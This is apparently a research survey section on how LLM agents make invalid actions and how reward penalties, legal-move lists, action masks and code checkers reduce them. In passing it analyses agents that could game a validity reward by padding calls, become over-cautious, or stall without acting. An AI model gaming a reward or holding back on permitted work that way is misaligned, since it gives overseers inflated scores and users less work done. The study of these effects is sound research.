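Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested a related edit at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over the task from these points. With the original history, they got 50% of the next few entries right. In another condition, the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The false history gave the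 models no reason to fix the entry, and their accuracy fell to 44%.

When the researchers kept the mistake in the history and added a truthful note with the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. The note's truthfulness may not explain the whole gain, because the note also came in a user message and made clear that work remained, while the rewritten history showed the entry as finished.

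A false report of failure can also cause harm. In another test, Pakhomov and colleagues told models that an action had changed nothing when it had in fact added a record to a database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of these runs, compared with 4% when it received the true confirmation. In a payment system, repeating the action could send the money twice.

### Penalties for invalid actions

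Developers can also train agents to make fewer invalid actions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, an agent that finishes after ten invalid actions gets the same reward as one that makes none.

The usual remedy is to penalize invalid actions in the reward. In ALFWorld, *VETTA* (2026) gives 10 for success and subtracts 0.1 for each invalid action, so 100 invalid actions would cancel a success. *GTR* (2025) uses a version of ALFWorld with images. It gives 50 for completing the task and 1 for reaching a subgoal, and subtracts 1 for each invalid action.

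A penalty can train an agent only against failures that the program can detect. *T²PO* (2026) penalises output in the wrong format, so a well-formatted illegal move gets no extra penalty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of WebShop that ignores unavailable clicks and returns the same page without an error message. Its training method instead penalises duplicate observations, which covers every ignored click but can also penalise a legal return to an earlier page.

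Wang and colleagues propose a different method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a validity score:

R_tool = valid calls / all calls, or 0 if the agent made no calls.

The method then compares each score with those of the other attempts in the group:

A_tool = (R_tool − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. It calculates A_acc in the same way from task success, scored as 0 or 1, and combines the two:

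A = (1 − λ)A_acc + λA_tool.

Training makes an attempt's choices more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The weight λ sets how much validity counts, and was 0.17 in ALFWorld. Every token in an attempt gets the same value of A, so the method doesn't single out the invalid actions. *VETTA* instead applies the penalty to the turn in which the invalid action occurred.

Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, with validity scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Every A_acc is 0 because all four attempts had the same outcome. The values of A_tool are about 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, so after weighting by 0.17 the attempt with the highest validity gets an A of 0.20. If a developer instead added weighted validity to the reward and normalised the total once, that attempt would get 1.16 however small the weight, because the weight cancels out in the division. On tasks that the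 model never solves, training would then reward high-validity failures much more strongly than TFAS does.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld.

| Training | Success | Episodes with an error | Success in those episodes | Error token density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 27.0% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Task success only | 31.2% | 18.3% | 21.0% | 8.7% |
| Validity added to the reward | 33.6% | 18.0% | 35.7% | 8.0% |
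| TFAS | 41.2% | 15.8% | 52.4% | 2.8% |

TFAS raised the average success rate over three training runs to 41.4%, from 31.2% with training on task success alone, and a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. It also cut error token density by about two-thirds. In the other five combinations of model and environment that Wang and colleagues tested, TFAS again had the highest success rate and the lowest error token density.

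The researchers found that, across the six combinations, larger drops in error token density always came with larger gains in success. This fits the idea that shorter failure records improve later decisions, but better decisions would also produce shorter failure records. Success can also rise when density does. When the researchers added validity to the smaller Qwen3-4B's reward in ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 17.8% to 20.9%, and its error token density rose from 23.7% to 36.1%.

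### Rules, caution or recovery

An agent can avoid invalid actions without learning much about the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk can always move to either of the other pegs. An agent that moved only that disk would have a perfect validity score but never solve a puzzle with two or more disks.

The validity score in TFAS could encourage this kind of caution. An agent with nine valid calls and one invalid call scores 90%, and ten more harmless calls would raise its score to 95%. A fixed penalty for each invalid action doesn't reward extra calls, although an agent could reduce the penalty by doing less. Rewarding task success counters both problems, as long as it has enough weight. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on a chart-reading task fell when they set λ too high.

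Caution alone can't explain the ALFWorld result, because the agent also finished more tasks. Better knowledge of the rules doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain either. An agent that had learned the rules should have more error-free episodes, but for Qwen3-8B the share of episodes with an error fell only from 18.3% to 15.8%. The drop is probably real, because all three TFAS runs had a lower share than any of the three runs trained on task success alone, but it is small compared with the ten-point rise in success.

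Behavior after the first error changed much more. The reported density is an average over all episodes, including those without errors. Dividing it by the share of episodes with an error shows that failures made up about 48% of the history in those episodes after training on task success alone, and about 18% after TFAS. The agent's success rate in those episodes rose from 21.0% to 52.4%. In its error-free episodes, the TFAS agent succeeded about 39% of the time, close to the untrained model's 40.1%. The training seems mostly to have taught this model to recover from errors.

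The share of Qwen3-4B's episodes with an error fell from 84.2% to 64.1%, so the model may have learned more about which actions are valid. But the improvement could have come from better formatting, because the validity score counts malformed calls as well as actions that the environment rejects.

Researchers could test directly whether training teaches the model the rules or only makes it more cautious. They could show it the same ALFWorld situations before and after training and ask which actions on a fixed list are valid, including actions it would rarely choose. A model that had learned the rules should judge the whole list more accurately, whereas one that had only become cautious might avoid the risky actions without judging them any better. Changing one of the rules would then show whether the model applies the rules it is given or has memorised which actions usually work in ALFWorld.

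## Supplying legality from outside: move lists, learned constraints and code checkers

A developer can have other code supply the legal moves or catch the illegal ones, instead of training the model to propose different moves. The five main ways to do this differ in how much work they leave to the model.

| Remedy | What the model still has to do | Can an illegal action reach the environment? |
|---|---|---|
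| List of legal moves in the prompt | Choose a move and copy it correctly | Yes |
| Tool that returns the list on request | Call the tool, then choose and copy | Yes |
| Checker that rejects a move and asks again | Find a legal move within the allowed retries | If the checker misses it, or the harness plays the last attempt anyway |
| Filter that offers only legal moves | Pick an option | Only if the filter is wrong |
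| Code that chooses the move | Nothing during play | Only if the code is wrong |

### Lists of legal moves

In the chess games run by Kolasani and colleagues, one of the model's three commands returns the list of legal moves. The model has up to ten turns of conversation for each chess move, and three attempts on each turn to give a valid action. It loses the game if it exceeds either limit. *SituatedThinker* (2025) includes a similar tool for text adventures, which returns every command the game currently accepts.

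The models played chess against an opponent that moved at random, and they could always ask for a list of legal moves. Non-reasoning models still lost 71.9% of their games through errors in following instructions, and reasoning models lost 24.4% this way. The opponent checkmated non-reasoning models in only 2.8% of games and never checkmated reasoning models. These averages cover the 44 models that scored at all and exclude another 35 that lost every game through such errors.

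Most of the individual mistakes were unreadable commands, which a list of moves can't prevent. The tools also let models fail in a new way, by repeatedly asking for the board and the list without ever moving. This is usually the cause when a model runs out of turns, which is how Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games.

Kolasani and colleagues then varied the help they gave two models at low reasoning settings, with 30 games per condition. The table shows the percentage of possible points scored, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

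| Board and list | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board, list through a tool (standard) | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary board, list always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| FEN board, list through a tool | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN board, no list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

When the board was given in FEN both with and without the move list, removing the list lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 26.6 points and o4-mini's by 8.3. The o4-mini drop amounts to two and a half wins in 30 games, so it could be chance. The paper's appendix uses this comparison, but its main text suggests that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning. Compared with the standard setting, Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7 to 36.7 without the list, while o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 86.7. These changes can't be attributed to the list alone, because the test without it also switched the board to FEN to show castling rights,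 which the ordinary board leaves out.

Some models mainly needed help with the commands. Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had a GPT-4.1 model write the final command. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 32.3% to 62.9%, and every game reached a natural end. A similar combination raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini can't have supplied much of the chess skill, because a combination of only that model never won a game.

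*ChessArena* (Liu et al.) tested single moves in 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt, and also counted how often the model chose one of the three best moves according to the chess engine Stockfish.

| Player | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
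| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Random legal player | n/a | 100% | n/a | 14.8% |

The list made nearly all the moves legal, but GPT-4.1 still gave an illegal answer in one position in 40. With the list, it gave about 260 more legal answers but found 34 fewer top-three moves. Drops of about three points could be due to chance, so the list may not have made these three models' choices worse, but it didn't make them better. Qwen3-8B's legality improved the most, yet it still chose top moves slightly less often than the random player.

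### Filters and action masking

Action masking, the older form of filtering, comes from reinforcement learning. A neural network gives every action a raw score, the mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Masking the third changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

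The mask also keeps the agent from learning about the invalid action, because training leaves a masked action's score unchanged on that turn. Huang and Ontañón tested the effect in a small strategy game in which the agent harvests resources. With a mask on the choice of units, agents earned an average of 40 points on every map size. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the average fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps. They had learned to harvest but still relied on the mask to know which units they could use.

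Penalties did worse in the same game. On the three larger maps, agents averaged one point or less at every penalty setting. On the smallest map, agents that lost a full point for each invalid action stopped choosing invalid units but harvested nothing. A reward for valid actions can encourage the same kind of caution.

A harness can restrict a language model to legal moves by numbering the legal actions and accepting only one of those numbers as output. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested this in hexfolk, a strategy game about expanding cities and capturing the enemy capital. Lucca wrote the game for the experiment, so no model could have seen it in training. When Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B wrote their actions freely, 98% were invalid. Many were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, which the prompt explicitly prohibited.

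With the filter, neither model made an invalid move, but both played worse than a player that chose legal actions at random. Llama won 5 of 50 games against it and lost 37, while Ministral won 1 and lost 47. Both models tended to end their turns early. Besides ending the turn, Llama took an average of 0.9 actions per turn and Ministral 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player. The option to end the turn always came last in the list, but in a later test with two locally run models, neither played better than the random player even when the options were shuffled.

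These models are small, and Lucca tested no frontier model. Nimble, a model built to choose among options, also chose only from legal actions and beat the random player in all 50 games, so the filter did not cause the other models' losses. Larger models have also failed with a filter. None of those that Schepanowski and Ling tested solved an 8-puzzle when the harness offered only legal moves.

### Constraints learned from rejected actions

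A filter needs a complete set of rules, which a developer may not have for a house or a website. The dual-memory method of Wen and colleagues learns some of the rules from failures. An agent first attempts 50 practice tasks, and the method sorts its actions by whether the environment executed or rejected them. GPT-4o compares the two groups, explains why the rejected actions failed, and turns each explanation into a short Python check. When a check blocks an action in a later task, it also returns an error message and suggests a correction.

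The method then runs each check on the practice record and discards any that would have blocked a valid action. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the check that catches the most remaining failures. In ALFWorld, the practice tasks produced 644 valid actions and 159 invalid ones. GPT-4o wrote 17 checks, 15 passed the test, and the method kept six. These mostly test whether the agent's hands are free and whether it can reach an object. For WebShop, two checks were enough. They test whether the current page allows a search and whether the item to be clicked is on the page.

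These checks form the "feasibility memory". The second memory, the "progress memory", contains plans drawn from successful runs.

| Version, 134 ALFWorld tasks | Invalid-action rate | Tasks finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither memory | 16.7% | 76.9% | 22.6 |
| Plans only | 26.3% | 85.8% | 20.5 |
| Checks only | 13.0% | 90.3% | 20.3 |
| Both | 11.8% | 94.8% | 14.6 |

Adding the checks to the plans cut the invalid-action rate by more than half, and the agent finished 12 more tasks. Some invalid actions remained because the checks cover only the kinds of failure that came up in practice, and because the harness plays the agent's final revision even if the checks still reject it.

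On a subset of 50 tasks, Wen and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt instead of enforcing them with code. The invalid-action rate fell from 21.6% to 12.1%, close to the 11.0% reached with the code checks, so missing information probably explains a good part of the invalid actions in ALFWorld. But the agent finished fewer tasks with the rules in its prompt (42) than with no rules (44) or with the code checks (47). Wen and colleagues suggest that written rules can make an agent too cautious, though with so few tasks the differences may be due to chance.

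Their strict test for false alarms matters because proposals are usually valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker for shell commands that catches 95.8% of invalid commands but also flags 10.0% of valid ones. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the checker would stop 48 invalid ones and 95 valid ones. About two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong, and an agent that believed them would learn false rules. All the false alarms came from the check of command options against help texts, which can be incomplete. The checks for syntax and for whether a program exists caught half of the errors without any false alarms.

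### Checkers that the model writes

Illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition on Game Arena. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write its own checker. For each of 145 text games, it wrote two Python functions, one that proposes a move from the text of the board and one that checks whether a given move is legal.

The harness runs this code in ten copies of the game and stops a copy when the code crashes or plays an illegal move. It then gives the model up to five of the failures, with their error messages, to use in rewriting the code. The model revises both functions if the checking function approved the illegal move, but only the function that proposed the move if the checking function correctly rejected it.

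The harness keeps every version of the code in a tree, scored by its share of legal moves. A tree search picks which version to refine next, favouring those with high scores but sometimes trying others in case the best version so far can't be improved much. The process ends when all the moves are legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average for the 32 games that Lou and colleagues used to test playing strength, and 64 rounds for chess.

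In new test runs of all 145 games, the code made only legal moves. Lou and colleagues had removed the lists of available moves that some games provide, so the code couldn't copy from them. But the test doesn't measure how often a checker rejects legal moves. The model revises the code only after illegal moves, so a checker that approved only one legal move in each position could also score 100%.

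During play, Flash proposed the moves, and the harness prompted it again with a warning whenever the checker judged a move illegal. Illegal moves still got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games, and in those games 96.6% to 99.9% of moves were legal. One likely reason is that Flash proposed kinds of illegal move that the code's own proposals had never tested.

Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro had no checker, so some of Flash's wins may have come from Pro's illegal moves. The result shows that a checker can make up for a difference in model size, but it doesn't show that Flash became the better strategist.

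Lou and colleagues also had Flash write programs that choose every move themselves, with revisions guided by the game's reward as well as legality. In the 16 one-player games, these programs made no illegal moves and earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1. GPT-5.2 earned 0.844 at its high reasoning setting, and Flash with a checker earned 0.745. The programs had the advantage of up to 256 rounds of practice on each game, whereas GPT-5.2 had none.

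### Correct code and illegal play

Peg Jump, one of the one-player puzzles, is the clearest case of a model that can write a rule but doesn't follow it. Flash needed only one call to write code that made legal moves throughout the test. When it played the puzzle directly, 68.0% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.3% when it used the checker. The checker was therefore not perfect, but Flash had clearly coded most of the rules, even though it didn't reliably follow them in play.

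Chess is weaker evidence of this kind because, after 64 rounds of feedback, the code may contain rules that the model learned only from its mistakes. The results also don't show which step fails when the model itself plays, because a program reads the board and applies the rules the same way every time, which avoids both misread positions and forgotten checks.

A model that makes only legal moves can still plan poorly. In the Fifteen Puzzle, a larger version of the 8-puzzle, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning made only legal moves but earned a reward of 0.183, compared with 0.597 for the program that Flash wrote. In Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5.2 without reasoning also made only legal moves but earned 0.8, while every other player in the comparison earned the full reward.

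### Scores with and without help

Without a list of legal moves or a checker, a model's score depends on how well it reads the position, applies the rules and chooses among the legal moves. A reliable list or checker makes the score depend mostly on how well the model chooses. Comparing a model that has this help with one that doesn't can therefore give the wrong ranking. On the *ChessArena* leaderboard, GPT-4.1 with a list is rated 1,686, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, at 1,616. When both have the list, Gemini leads by 1,819 to 1,686, and when neither has it they are almost level. These ratings are uncertain by about 100 points or more.

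*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) runs ALFWorld in two versions. The "list" version gives the agent the actions that are possible at the current step. The "no-list" version gives only general patterns, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", so the agent has to work out which objects and places fit.

A list of legal moves also contains information about the position. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi prompt lists B to A, B to C and C to A. The agent can infer that B has the smallest top disk, C has a larger one, and A is empty or has the largest. An agent that had lost track of the disks could use the list to correct itself, so an improvement with the list doesn't show that the agent had been missing a rule.

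The rate of illegal first attempts therefore indicates what a model knows about the rules only if researchers measure it without giving the model a list of legal moves and count the proposals that a checker blocks. The success rate with the checker better predicts how the whole system will perform in use.
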